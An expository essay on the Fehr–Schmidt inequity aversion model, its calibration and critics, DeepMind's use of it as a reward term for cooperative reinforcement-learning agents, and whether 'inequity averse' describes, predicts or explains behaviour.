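# Inequity aversion in people and in reinforcement learners: is the name still justified when the utility function causes the behaviour?

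## What is the Fehr–Schmidt model, and what does it mean to build it into an agent?

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes, strong enough that a person will give up some money to make an outcome more equal. In economics, the phrase usually refers to a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). The formula is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, with higher scores for the outcomes a person would choose over others. It starts with the person's own earnings, then subtracts one penalty if other people earn more and another if they earn less. Fehr and Schmidt chose the sizes of these penalties to match how people bargain in laboratory experiments.

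Nearly twenty years later, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used the same formula to train artificial agents. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), the agents gather apples in simple video games where each agent gains by acting selfishly but the whole group suffers if all of them do. The researchers made the formula part of the reward, the score that training pushes an agent to raise, so an agent could lose points both for falling behind its neighbours and for pulling ahead of them. They kept the name, describing the agents as inequity-averse and at one point as "guilty agents".

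Fehr and Schmidt looked for penalties that would reproduce behaviour already on record. Hughes and colleagues used nearly the same arithmetic, but they set the penalties first, and the behaviour then emerged from training.

### The ultimatum game

The economic research starts with a game that Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a fixed sum, say $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. Both players get the proposed amounts if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise.

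If both players care only about money, and the proposer knows it, the responder accepts any positive amount, because even a cent is better than nothing. The proposer therefore offers a cent and keeps $9.99. Real players usually offer far more. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006), which surveys hundreds of these experiments, reports that the vast majority of offers are between 40 and 50 percent of the money, and that responders refuse offers below 20 percent with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. High stakes make little difference. In an Indonesian study that Fehr and Schmidt tabulated in 1999, the sum to be split was worth three months of the subjects' income, yet 57 percent of offers were still between 40 and 50 percent of the total, and only 5 percent were below 20 percent.

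Pure self-interest cannot explain the refusals. A responder who turns down $2 of $10 gives up $2 to make a stranger lose $8, and gets nothing for it later. The offers are more ambiguous, since a selfish proposer who fears a refusal will also look generous. In the dictator game, a variant in which the recipient cannot refuse, proposers give less, on average 10 to 25 percent of the money, though most still give something.

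Other experiments produced very unequal outcomes, so economists could not take all this to show that people want fair ones. Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir had nine proposers compete to get a single responder to accept their offer. In all four countries where they ran the experiment, the responder was taking the whole sum after five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt wanted one function that would account for both the even splits and the lopsided ones.

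### The formula

For two players, i and j, who earn xᵢ and xⱼ, the function is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The expression max(…, 0) equals the gap when the gap is positive and zero otherwise, so only one penalty can apply at a time. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind. The technical term is disadvantageous inequity aversion, and the everyday word is envy. The weight β sets the penalty for being ahead: advantageous inequity aversion, or, colloquially, guilt. With n players the function becomes

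Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over all the players j other than i. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the penalties from growing merely because the group is larger.

Suppose three people earn $10, $6 and $2, and the one in the middle has α = 1 and β = 0.25. She earns $4 less than one person and $4 more than the other. Envy lowers her utility by 1 × 4/2 = 2 and guilt lowers it by 0.25 × 4/2 = 0.5, so her utility is 6 − 2 − 0.5 = 3.5. She would prefer everyone to earn $5, which would give her a utility of 5, even though she would earn $1 less.

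The $8 gap between the other two people does not enter her sum, which is why Fehr and Schmidt call the aversion "self-centered". Nobody's intentions enter it either. Equal earnings are also the neutral point in the formula, from which people measure unfairness. Fehr and Schmidt defend that choice for the laboratory, where subjects arrive as equals, know nothing about one another and are given their roles at random. They consider it an empirical question whom people compare themselves with elsewhere.

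Fehr and Schmidt also require the weights to satisfy β ≤ α and 0 ≤ β < 1. The condition β ≤ α means that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. They support this condition with a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, who asked people to rank outcomes that differed in what they and another person received. Subjects strongly disliked earning less than the other person. Many also disliked earning more, though less strongly. The pattern resembles loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

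Fehr and Schmidt require β to be less than 1 because at β = 1 someone who is ahead would be willing to throw away a dollar just to shrink her lead, which they find very implausible. At β = 0.5, she is already indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the person behind, since giving it away shrinks the gap by two dollars. They also require β ≥ 0, which excludes people who enjoy being ahead. They believe that such people exist but leave them out on the ground that they would hardly change the predicted outcomes in these games. There is no upper limit on α. Someone who is behind will pay a dollar if doing so takes at least (1 + α)/α dollars from the person ahead. For α = 4 that is $1.25, and the bargaining data suggest that a few people do have an α that high.

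Both penalties grow linearly, so the model predicts that in the dictator game a person with β above 0.5 will give half and a person with β below 0.5 will give nothing. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, however, about 60 percent of the subjects gave an amount between nothing and half. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge the mismatch and point out that a curved penalty for being ahead would remove it.

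### How a refusal becomes a number

For responders in the ultimatum game the formula yields a precise rule. Set the total to 1 and write s for the share on offer. If s is below one half, acceptance gives the responder s and the proposer 1 − s, which leaves a gap of 1 − 2s in the proposer's favour. The responder's utility from accepting is therefore

s − α(1 − 2s)

A refusal leaves both players with zero and no gap between them, so its utility is 0. The responder accepts when s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0. Collecting the terms in s gives s(1 + 2α) ≥ α, or

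s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

The responder accepts any offer of half or more, because with β below 1 the loss from guilt is always smaller than the gain. The threshold for accepting lower offers is a quarter of the money when α = 0.5, a third when α = 1, and 4/9, or about 44 percent, when α = 4. It stays below one half however large α becomes.

The rule can also be used to infer a person's α from their behaviour. If a responder follows the formula and refuses $3 out of $10, her α must be at least 0.75. Fehr and Schmidt used this reasoning to sort an imagined population into types.

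| α | Share of people | Smallest share accepted | Loss to the person ahead that makes a $1 sacrifice worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | any positive offer | none is large enough |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | $3.00 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | $2.00 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | $1.25 |

Fehr and Schmidt based β on proposers' offers in the experiments. They assigned β = 0.6 to the roughly 40 percent of proposers who suggested an equal split, β = 0.25 to the 30 percent who offered at least 40 percent of the money but less than half, and β = 0 to the remaining 30 percent, who offered less than 40 percent.

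Even a proposer with β = 0 does best to offer a third if he knows the proportions in the table. He can expect nine responders in ten to accept, for an average take of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. An offer of 4/9 is safe but leaves him with only 0.56, and an offer of a quarter brings in an average of 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45. Some offers in the data that look generous are therefore made to avoid rejection.

Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of weights that agrees with the results of ultimatum games, then checked whether it also agrees with the results of market games and public-goods games. People often say that they "fitted" the model to experimental data, but they did not estimate the weights jointly from all of these games, and they did no statistical estimation even for the ultimatum game. They call their figure of 10 percent at α = 4 conservative, and they introduce one of the groups of 30 percent with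 the word "say". Replying to critics of the calibration in *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) insist that they never claimed to have estimated anything and that the ultimatum data leave many degrees of freedom. They add that they don't mind if the critics prefer the term "parameterization".

The freedom to choose parameter values matters most for β. A proposer with any β above 0.5 offers an equal split, so the ultimatum data give no reason to choose 0.6 over 0.55 or 0.9.

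### Public goods, with and without punishment

In a public-goods game each member of a group receives an endowment y and decides how much of it, g, to put into a common pot. All decide at the same time. Every dollar in the pot then pays a dollars to each member, whether or not that member contributed:

xᵢ = y − gᵢ + a · (g₁ + … + gₙ)

The marginal return a is smaller than 1 but larger than 1/n, so a contribution costs the contributor money but makes the group richer. Suppose four players have $20 each and a is 0.5. If all of them contribute everything, the pot holds $80 and each player leaves with $40, compared with $20 if nobody contributes. But if one player holds back while the other three contribute, that player keeps $20 and receives $30 from the pot, for a total of $50, while the contributors get $30 each. Each contributed dollar returns 50 cents to the contributor, so a player who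 cares only about money contributes nothing.

Inequity aversion changes this less than one might expect. A player who puts a dollar in the pot gets back a in cash and at most β in relief from guilt, so anyone with a + β < 1 keeps everything, whatever the others do. At a = 0.5, that is everyone with β below 0.5, or 60 percent of the assumed population. These people also discourage the others from contributing, because a contributor falls behind a free-rider and suffers envy. Let k be the number of players with a + β < 1. Fehr and Schmidt prove that if k/(n − 1) is larger than a/2, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. (An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.) In a group of four with a = 0.5, one such player is enough to rule out any contributions in equilibrium, since 1/3 is larger than 1/4.

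Cooperation therefore requires all four players to have β above 0.5. The chance of that in a randomly drawn group is 0.4⁴, or 2.56 percent, so the model predicts near-total free riding. Across twelve sets of results with 1,042 subjects in all, 73 percent of subjects contributed nothing in the final round, and the share in each set ranged from 54 to 89 percent.

Fehr and Schmidt judge the model consistent with most individual choices and suspect that randomness in human choice explains much of the rest. That is fair, but a theory of pure selfishness also predicts total free riding, so the check mainly shows that a population with many fair-minded people can behave as badly as a selfish one. Comparing two conditions in experiments by Isaac and Walker does favour the Fehr–Schmidt model. When the marginal return was 0.3, 83 percent of subjects contributed nothing, compared with 57 percent when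 it was 0.75. Inequity aversion predicts less free riding at the higher return, while pure selfishness predicts no difference.

The market with nine competing proposers does not test the parameter values, because the responder takes everything for any α and β. No single proposer can prevent an unequal result, so each would rather outbid the others and be the winner. A market with one proposer and five competing responders is more informative, because a single responder with α = 0 is enough to drive the price to zero. The chance that a group of five contains such a responder is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. In the final round of the one experiment available in 1999, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept zero.

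In 1996, Fehr and Gächter ran a public-goods game with punishment. After learning what everyone had contributed, each player could reduce any other player's earnings, paying roughly 20 cents for each dollar taken away. About 80 percent of the subjects contributed their whole endowment in the final round, while most of the same people contributed close to nothing when punishment was unavailable. Selfish players would have contributed nothing in either case, because none of them would pay to punish.

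Envy explains the difference in the model. A free rider earns more than the contributors, and a contributor with a high α gains more from closing that gap than the punishment costs her. Without punishment, the same high α makes her reluctant to contribute, because she hates being exploited. Fehr and Schmidt use the name "conditionally cooperative enforcers" for people who will contribute if others do, because a + β ≥ 1 (where a is the marginal return), and who have enough envy to make their threat to punish credible. In the experiment's groups of four, with a marginal return of 0.4, one enforcer with α of at least 1.5 can sustain cooperation, and so can two enforcers with α = 1.

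To turn this into a probability, Fehr and Schmidt assume that the two weights are perfectly correlated, so that everyone with α = 1 or α = 4 has β = 0.6, though they admit this is not fully realistic. A group then lacks the enforcers it needs only if nobody has α = 4 and at most one member has α = 1. The chance of that is 0.6⁴ + 4 × 0.3 × 0.6³, or about 39 percent, so about 61 percent of groups can sustain full cooperation.

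In such groups, any common level of contribution, including zero, is an equilibrium, so full contribution is possible but not guaranteed. Fehr and Schmidt expect players to settle on this outcome because it is the best one that treats everybody alike. The calculation also depends on their choice of β = 0.6 for the generous 40 percent. With a = 0.4, the condition a + β ≥ 1 requires a β of at least 0.6, so those players only just qualify as enforcers. A value of 0.55 would have fit the ultimatum data equally well, but no group would have contained an enforcer.

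### Reward, policy and training

In reinforcement learning, a program learns its behaviour by trial and error. The programmer writes a reward, which is a number the program receives after each step, and a learning procedure that makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. She does not specify what the program should do in each situation. The program is called an agent, and the world it acts in is called the environment. In the games of Hughes and colleagues, the environment is a two-dimensional grid. The agent observes a 15-by-15 patch of cells, picks one of eight to ten actions, such as moving, turning or firing a beam, and receives a reward of 1 for every apple it collects.

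The agent learns a policy, a rule that takes the current observation and returns a probability for each possible action. The policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to increase the total reward over time. Later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, an apple a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an apple now. Long delays also make learning harder because many other things happen between an action and its consequence, and it is hard to determine which of them mattered. This difficulty is called temporal credit assignment.

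Hughes and colleagues trained their agents with a method called asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C. The same network produces the policy (the "actor") and a forecast of future reward (the "critic"). After a few steps, the procedure adds the reward received to the critic's forecast of the reward still to come, and compares the sum with the critic's earlier forecast. If the sum is higher, the procedure adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely in similar situations, and if it is lower, less likely. Twenty-four copies of each agent play at once in separate copies of the game, and the agent learns from all of their experience.

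Five agents share each game, and each learns from its own experience while the other four are also learning. An action that earned reward early in training may stop earning it once the others have changed their policies, so the learning problem keeps changing. If each agent's reward counts only its own apples, training favours whatever brings it apples, and what happens to the others matters only when it affects its own harvest.

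A designer who wants a different result can change the reward. The extrinsic reward is what the environment gives the agent, 1 per apple. Hughes and colleagues subtract penalties for envy and guilt from it, using a version of the formula adapted to games that unfold over time, and train each agent on the result, called the subjective reward. They tried a range of weights rather than taking them from a human population, and got their strongest results with α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. These values make the agents more envious than the most envious type in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution and nearly free of guilt.

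If a person refuses $3 out of $10, an economist has grounds to assign her an α of at least 0.75 and call her "inequity averse", which names either her behaviour or whatever in her caused it. The designers of the DeepMind agents instead set α in the code before training, and the agents came to act as they did because training penalised them for inequality. This raises the question of what justifies calling the agents inequity averse too.

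## Does "inequity averse" summarise a person's choices or say what causes them?

An economist who calls a responder inequity averse because she refused $3 out of $10 may mean only that her choices fit the Fehr–Schmidt formula with an α of at least 0.75, or may mean that she refused because she dislikes having less than the proposer. The first claim can be true when the second is false. She might have refused out of anger at the proposer, or because she grew up with a rule against accepting the smaller share, and the formula would fit her refusal just as well. Economists have disagreed since the 1930s about which kind of claim they make when they write down a utility function.

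### Utility as a record of choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to rid the theory of consumer behaviour of utility, which nobody could observe. He started from choices alone and required only that they be consistent, so that someone who picks one bundle of goods when another is available never picks the other when the first is available. Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. A person whose choices from every set of options satisfy the axiom acts as if she were maximising something. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Daniel Hausman sketches the proof that all her options can be ranked, without cycles, so that she always picks the highest-ranked one she can get.

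A utility function puts numbers on that ranking. Where no risk is involved, any numbers will do as long as higher-ranked options get higher ones. For example, multiplying every utility in the Fehr–Schmidt formula by ten would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The weights α and β still matter, because they determine which trades a person will accept. On the revealed-preference reading, α = 1 is only a summary of a responder's choices, including her indifference between accepting a third of the money and leaving both players with nothing.

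Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend this position in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Hausman quotes their remark that in standard economics "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous".

The game theorist Ken Binmore uses the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. Adam and Eve each play Dove or Hawk. Two Doves get 3 each and two Hawks get 2 each, while a Hawk who meets a Dove gets 4 and leaves the Dove with 1. Binmore derives these numbers from the players' choices, so the 4 is not a prize that tempts Adam to play Hawk. The theorist first asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had played Dove. If Adam would play Hawk, the theorist gives him a larger number for that outcome than for the one where both play Dove. The theorist then asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had played Hawk.

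In a passage that Lehtinen (2011) quotes in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Binmore considers it "nonsense to say that Adam chooses the former because its utility is greater", since the theorist derived the utilities from Adam's choices. He calls this mistake the "causal utility fallacy". The same argument applies to the ultimatum game, where a responder with α = 1 has a utility of 3 − 4 = −1 if she accepts $3 out of $10, and 0 if she refuses. By Binmore's argument, it would be a fallacy to say that she refuses because −1 is less than 0, since the theorist assigned −1 to accepting because she would refuse.

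Lehtinen objects that we cannot derive a game's payoffs from the choices made in that same game. An observer sees only the outcome the players reach, and no player chooses among all the outcomes. Binmore's questions concern a situation in which Eve has already moved, but in the game Adam has to move without knowing what she will do. Similarly, in the ultimatum game only the responder chooses between acceptance and refusal, yet an economist who wants to predict the proposer's offer has to know how the proposer ranks the two. Lehtinen agrees with Binmore that a utility number gives nobody a reason to act. But he does not think it is nonsense to say that Adam chose an outcome "because its utility is greater" if this is shorthand for saying that Adam prefers it and does what he prefers.

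### Preferences as causes

Hausman defends the mentalist reading, on which preferences are states of mind that combine with beliefs to cause choices. In his example, Jill takes a banana instead of an apple because she prefers the banana. He agrees with Binmore that utility is only a number marking an option's place in a ranking, so Jill does not take the banana for its extra utility. Unlike Binmore, however, he holds that the numbers represent a preference in Jill's mind that caused her choice.

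A preference in this sense takes account of everything the person considers relevant. If Bonnie would enjoy an evening with her friends but stays at home because she promised to babysit, economists say that she prefers to stay at home. So even a mentalist cannot infer inequity aversion from a refusal alone. The refusal may show that the responder prefers nothing for both players to $3 for her and $7 for him. Calling her inequity averse adds the claim that the gap between $3 and $7 was what mattered to her.

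The main argument against reducing preferences to choices is that choices also depend on beliefs. A proposer may make an equal offer because she dislikes being ahead, or because she is selfish and fears that a lower offer would be refused. In a public-goods game, a player with a high β who expects the others to free-ride may keep her money, just as a selfish player would. People with different preferences can therefore make the same choices, so nobody can infer preferences from choices without assuming something about beliefs.

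Fehr and Schmidt themselves use beliefs in this way. They mention evidence that people cooperate more in a Prisoner's Dilemma when it is called the "community game" than when it is called the "Wall Street Game". They argue that their model can accommodate this if the friendlier name makes players more optimistic about one another, which changes the players' beliefs but not the weights. An economist who wanted to speak only of choices could not give this explanation, because beliefs are no easier to observe than preferences.

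Beck (2024) gives a further argument, based on causality, in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. Economists often cite a preference to explain a choice. If the preference is just the pattern of choices, the explanation amounts to saying that the responder refused because she refused, and nothing can cause itself.

Consistent choices can even go against what a person wants. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a man whose choices reliably minimise his own happiness, perhaps because he follows a bad rule of thumb. His choices are consistent, so some utility function represents them, but it ranks his options in the opposite order to his desires. Concluding from the Fehr–Schmidt weights that people would be happier with equal shares therefore requires a claim about what people want or feel, in addition to a record of their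 choices.

Philosophers have recently defended revealed preference. Johanna Thoma points out that it lets economists ignore disputes about mental processes and apply their theory to any decision-maker, however it makes its choices. She also doubts that people have mental states as detailed as the preferences in economic models. Suppose a woman drinks coffee on an ordinary day because she likes the taste, and tea the next day because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to rank coffee on a day with a meeting separately from coffee on a day without one. The woman may never have formed preferences that detailed.

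Beck replies that a preference can be the whole mechanism that produces both choices, including the parts she is unaware of. He argues that if someone observed her only on days without meetings, a ranking that always puts coffee above tea would summarise those observations perfectly. But it would be wrong about what produces her choices, and would mispredict her choice on the day of the next meeting. Thoma handles the problem of beliefs by writing them into the description of the options, along with any other feature that would change the person's choice. Beck objects that her preferences respond to these same features, so the economist is still relying on preferences under another name.

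Kate Vredenburgh has replied to the causal argument. She argues that if a cause is anything we could change to change the effect, then preferences can explain choices even if they are themselves patterns of choice. Beck grants that one choice can cause another in this sense but considers the point trivial. It would allow a refusal today to affect a refusal tomorrow, but economists don't mean this when they explain either refusal by a preference.

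### Dispositions

The strongest argument for revealed preference is that economists often neither know nor need to know what goes on in people's heads. In *Preferences*, Guala accepts this but denies that preferences are therefore just behaviour. He treats them as dispositions, like the fragility of a vase. If we call a vase fragile, we mean that something about it will make it break if it falls. This is useful to someone carrying the vase, even if she knows nothing about its molecular structure. A preference is likewise something about a person that makes her choose in a certain way, given her beliefs.

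The same disposition can have different causes. In Guala's example, Tony once got food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza and has since refused pepperoni three times. He refused the first time because he felt nauseated, the second time because he remembered the illness and decided against it, and the third time out of habit. Each time, it is correct to say that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni.

Some dispositions of this kind have no psychological cause. Guala describes a hiring committee whose three members rank three candidates differently and vote on them two at a time. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's preferences are circular, as a confused person's might be, but the voting rule causes this, and none of the members is confused.

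For this reason Guala rejects both the mentalist and behavioural readings as general accounts of preferences. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, whom he quotes, count preferences as mental states because they play a role in motivating action, whatever they are made of. Guala accepts that "mental" can be defined that way, but he thinks the definition misses what economists disagree about, which is how much psychology they need to explain choices. He sees explaining why people have the preferences they do as a separate task for psychology.

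If "inequity averse" names a disposition, describing a responder who refused $3 this way implies that something fairly stable in her would also lead her to refuse similar offers and make similar sacrifices elsewhere. That something could be resentment, a principle or a habit.

### Friedman's billiard player

Many economists would say they can leave this question to philosophers, and they usually cite Milton Friedman's argument. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Friedman held that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, and that unrealistic assumptions are no objection if the predictions are accurate.

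One of Friedman's examples is an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he plays as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, could judge every angle exactly by eye, and could do the calculations instantly. Nobody believes the player actually does this, but Friedman trusted the hypothesis because a player who could not somehow make much the same shots would not be an expert. He argued similarly that firms behave as if they calculated how to maximise their returns, since firms whose returns fall far short of the maximum tend not to survive.

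This as-if defence differs from the revealed-preference reading. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that a statement about utility has no content beyond the choices. Friedman's hypothesis describes a process, the lightning calculation, but he does not claim that it takes place. He also does not deny that something in the player guides the cue.

*As-If Behavioral Economics* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2010) argues that economists who study fairness have inherited Friedman's as-if doctrine, even though they promise more psychological realism than their predecessors. The paper also reports Chris Starmer's objection that Friedman and Leonard Savage, who had used the argument together a few years earlier, rely on an unstated model of mental processes when they argue that economists may ignore such processes. For example, saying that an expert billiard player must somehow be able to work out the right shot already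 makes a claim about the player's mind.

Friedman's reason for trusting the hypothesis is also hard to apply to the ultimatum game. A billiard player who shoots badly loses his standing as an expert, and poor decisions can ruin a firm. No comparable pressure moves people towards the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Given the same low offers in a single round, a responder with α = 4 earns less than one with α = 0. Perhaps a reputation for refusing bad deals helps people in ordinary life, but somebody would have to show that. Until then, an economist who defends the formula on as-if grounds can cite only its predictions.

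### What Fehr and Schmidt say

Fehr and Schmidt define inequity aversion twice in their 1999 paper. In the introduction, it means that people "resist inequitable outcomes", that is, they are willing to give up some material payoff for a more equitable result. A page later, a person is inequity averse if he "dislikes outcomes that are perceived as inequitable". The first definition describes behaviour, while the second refers to two states of mind, dislike and perception.

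Much of Fehr and Schmidt's language is causal. They write that some people are "motivated by fairness considerations", that those who are behind "suffer", and that those who are ahead also "feel inequity". They also cite evidence about people's feelings, which they would have had no reason to do if their formula only summarised choices. Clark and Oswald (1996) studied roughly 10,000 people in Britain and estimated what someone with each person's characteristics could expect to earn. The higher this comparison income was, the less satisfied people were with their jobs, with other things held constant.

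Fehr and Schmidt are more guarded when they compare their model with Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, in which people reward kind intentions and punish hostile ones. They leave intentions out of their formula, but they do not claim that intentions are unimportant. They describe their model as "silent" as to why α and β are positive. Someone who wants to punish a mean proposer will "behave as if" she disliked being worse off, so her α in their model will be positive.

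In an ultimatum game experiment by Sally Blount (1995), the proposer chose the offer in one condition. In another, a random device chose it, and the responder knew this. Some responders refused unequal offers even from the random device, so they objected at least partly to the outcome itself. But responders demanded considerably more when the proposer had chosen the offer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a responder accepts a fifth of the money or more when a machine makes the offer, but insists on at least a third from a person. Solving the acceptance rule s = α/(1 + 2α) for α gives α = s/(1 − 2s), so her α is 1/3 with the machine and 1 with the person. Any given offer involves the same money and the same gap in both cases, so a fixed dislike of inequality cannot account for the difference. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that the weights differ between the two conditions, but they expect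 the weights to stay constant across games in which people make all the decisions, which includes every game in their paper.

They therefore go beyond the revealed-preference reading, because they believe that a concern for fairness causes the choices. But they do not insist that this concern is a dislike of inequality for its own sake. Their position is closest to Guala's, in that the weights measure a disposition without specifying its cause. The claim that "inequity aversion" merely summarises behaviour is one reading of the paper, but it is weaker than most of the paper's wording suggests.

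The name "inequity aversion" is more specific than the position, because it suggests that people object to the unequal outcome, while α also reflects any anger they feel at the person who proposed it. An economist who has only watched a responder bargain with people is like Beck's observer, who has only seen the coffee drinker on days without meetings. "She dislikes inequality" may fit all his observations and still lead him to mispredict her response when a machine makes the next offer.

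### Berg and Gigerenzer's charge of circularity

Berg and Gigerenzer think the Fehr–Schmidt model explains very little, whatever it is called, and describe its content as "barely more than a circular explanation". In their account, when participants in an ultimatum game share equally or turn down a positive offer, economists infer that the terms for other people's earnings have non-zero weights. The economists call these terms "social preferences", and then say that the participants shared or refused because of their social preferences.

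For the responder from the beginning of this section, the reasoning would be that she refused $3, so her α is at least 0.75, so she is inequity averse, and that is why she refused $3. The last step adds nothing to the first. Molière mocked doctors who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Naming a disposition does not explain how opium works, and Guala uses the joke to mark the limits of his own account.

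For a single game, the algebra supports Berg and Gigerenzer. If a responder insists on a minimum share s below one half, the equation α = s/(1 − 2s) gives a matching α. A minimum of 10 percent gives α = 0.125, and a minimum of 45 percent gives α = 4.5. If every responder can have her own α, the formula will fit almost any set of refusals. It could still fail if someone accepted $2 and refused $3, or refused more than half, but a rule as simple as "everybody has a minimum" would fit the same refusals. A good fit to one game is therefore poor evidence that people care about inequality.

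Berg and Gigerenzer also complain that the model does not describe how anyone decides. They say that, taken literally, it has a person work out, for every available option, the value of her own payoff, the utility she gains from being ahead and the utility she loses from falling behind, add these up with the right weights, and pick the option with the highest total. They find this absurd as psychology. (They also have one detail wrong, since being ahead lowers utility in the 1999 model.) The complaint counts against anyone who claims that people perform this calculation. Fehr and Schmidt make no such claim, and a mentalist does not need it, because a person can dislike a $7–$3 split and refuse it without doing any sums. But the complaint is a fair objection to the broader promise of behavioural economics to put more realistic psychology into economic models. Terms for envy and guilt may make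 people's motives in the model more realistic, but not the way they reach decisions.

The charge of circularity no longer holds once an economist uses weights from one game to predict what the same person will do in another, because the prediction can be wrong. Suppose the responder who refused $3 now takes part in a different experiment. She has $5, another player has $12, and she can pay $1 to reduce his earnings by $3. In the model, paying is worthwhile for anyone with an α above 0.5, and her refusal showed that hers is at least 0.75, so the model predicts that she will pay. She may well keep her dollar, in which case either her α has changed or the formula is wrong about her.

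A correct prediction would show that the refusal came from a lasting disposition, so "inequity averse" would be informative in the way that "fragile" is. But that disposition could be to punish greed rather than to dislike inequality. The second game could distinguish between these if a lottery had assigned the $5 and the $12. A person who dislikes unequal outcomes would still have a reason to pay, but a person who only punishes greed would not, because nobody had been greedy.

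Fehr and Schmidt ask for tests of this kind in the same 1999 paper. They propose putting one group of people through several experiments, estimating each person's weights from one experiment, and checking whether those weights fit the person's behaviour in the others. They also suggest grouping people by their inequity aversion before a public-goods game with punishment, in which only the strongly averse groups should contribute. In a particularly tough test, two people who were very inequity averse in other experiments would compete as proposers for a single responder. The model predicts that the responder will still get everything, as in the market with nine proposers.

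Fehr and Schmidt's own check in 1999 was weaker, because it compared one assumed distribution of weights with results from different people in different games. It was not circular, since a distribution chosen to fit ultimatum games could have failed to fit the other games. But it could not show that any individual has the same α in different games. Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked, whose 2007 critique Berg and Gigerenzer draw on, want economists to settle on one version of the model and use it to predict new data. They accuse Fehr and Schmidt of using very different weights for different data sets. If economists have to choose new weights for every game, the weights only describe the results of that game, and using them to explain those results is circular.

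## How well does the name hold up for people?

The Fehr–Schmidt formula describes a set of choices if some pair of weights reproduces them. It predicts choices if the weights are fixed beforehand and the choices then match the formula. It explains them only if people made them because they dislike unequal outcomes, as the name "inequity aversion" implies. Much of the dispute among economists over the model since 2005 has been about which of these claims the evidence supports.

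### The quarrel over the weights

In March 2005 the economist Avner Shaked posted a pamphlet criticising the model online and e-mailed it to more than 300 game theorists. He gave the full argument in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (Shaked, 2006). His main complaint was that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen the weights to fit results they already knew. The ultimatum data were consistent with any β from 0.5 up to 1 for the generous 40 percent, but Fehr and Schmidt picked 0.6, just high enough to fit the public-goods game with punishment. That value also fits the market game with competing responders, which needs enough people with β below 5/6.

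Shaked made the same objection to the assumption that the two weights are correlated. Fehr and Schmidt's ultimatum data did not track the same individuals in both roles, so they do not link a responder's α to a proposer's β. Yet cooperation under punishment depends on people with high values of both. Shaked reports that Fehr and Schmidt conceded in 2005 that the other experiments had influenced their choice of 0.6, but defended the value as plausible in its own right.

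He concluded that the 1999 weights are at most compatible with the punishment experiment. In his view, an economist who wants to explain a result has to choose the weights before the result is available, or by an established statistical method. This is a standard for prediction rather than explanation, because weights fixed in advance can still give the right numbers for the wrong reason.

Shaked also found that Fehr and Schmidt had proved their proposition about punishment only for groups of enforcers and entirely selfish players. In their assumed population, however, 30 percent of people are neither, with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25. The estimate that about 61 percent of groups could sustain full cooperation therefore applies the proposition to groups that the proof does not cover.

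Shaked and Ken Binmore then extended the attack to three papers on contracts that Fehr and Schmidt published between 2004 and 2008, some of them with colleagues. These papers assume a different population, in which 60 percent of people are selfish and 40 percent have α = 2 and β = 0.6. Binmore and Shaked charged that Fehr and Schmidt "feel free to change the parameters of their model" whenever new data arrive.

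Fehr and Schmidt answered in 2009 that they had used one distribution for all three papers. They said they had simplified the older one because contract games with several stages are very tedious to solve with four types of people, and even with two types each paper needed an appendix of 10 to 20 pages. The averages stay fairly close. Mean α falls from 0.85 in the 1999 distribution to 0.80 in the later one, and mean β falls from 0.32 to 0.24. But the share of wholly selfish people doubles, from 30 to 60 percent, which is more than a simplification because a single selfish player can wreck cooperation in their theory.

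In one of the contract experiments, an employer offered a wage, a worker chose how much effort to make, and the employer could then pay a voluntary bonus. The model predicted an average wage of 15.0 and an average effort of 5.4, close to the observed 15.0 and 5.2, but it underpredicted the average bonus, which was 10.4 rather than 6.2. Fehr and Schmidt admit that the model did less well with individuals, some of whom rewarded the same effort on one occasion but not on another. They also state that these results are no evidence for inequity aversion as a motive, because they had not designed the experiments to separate it from other motives.

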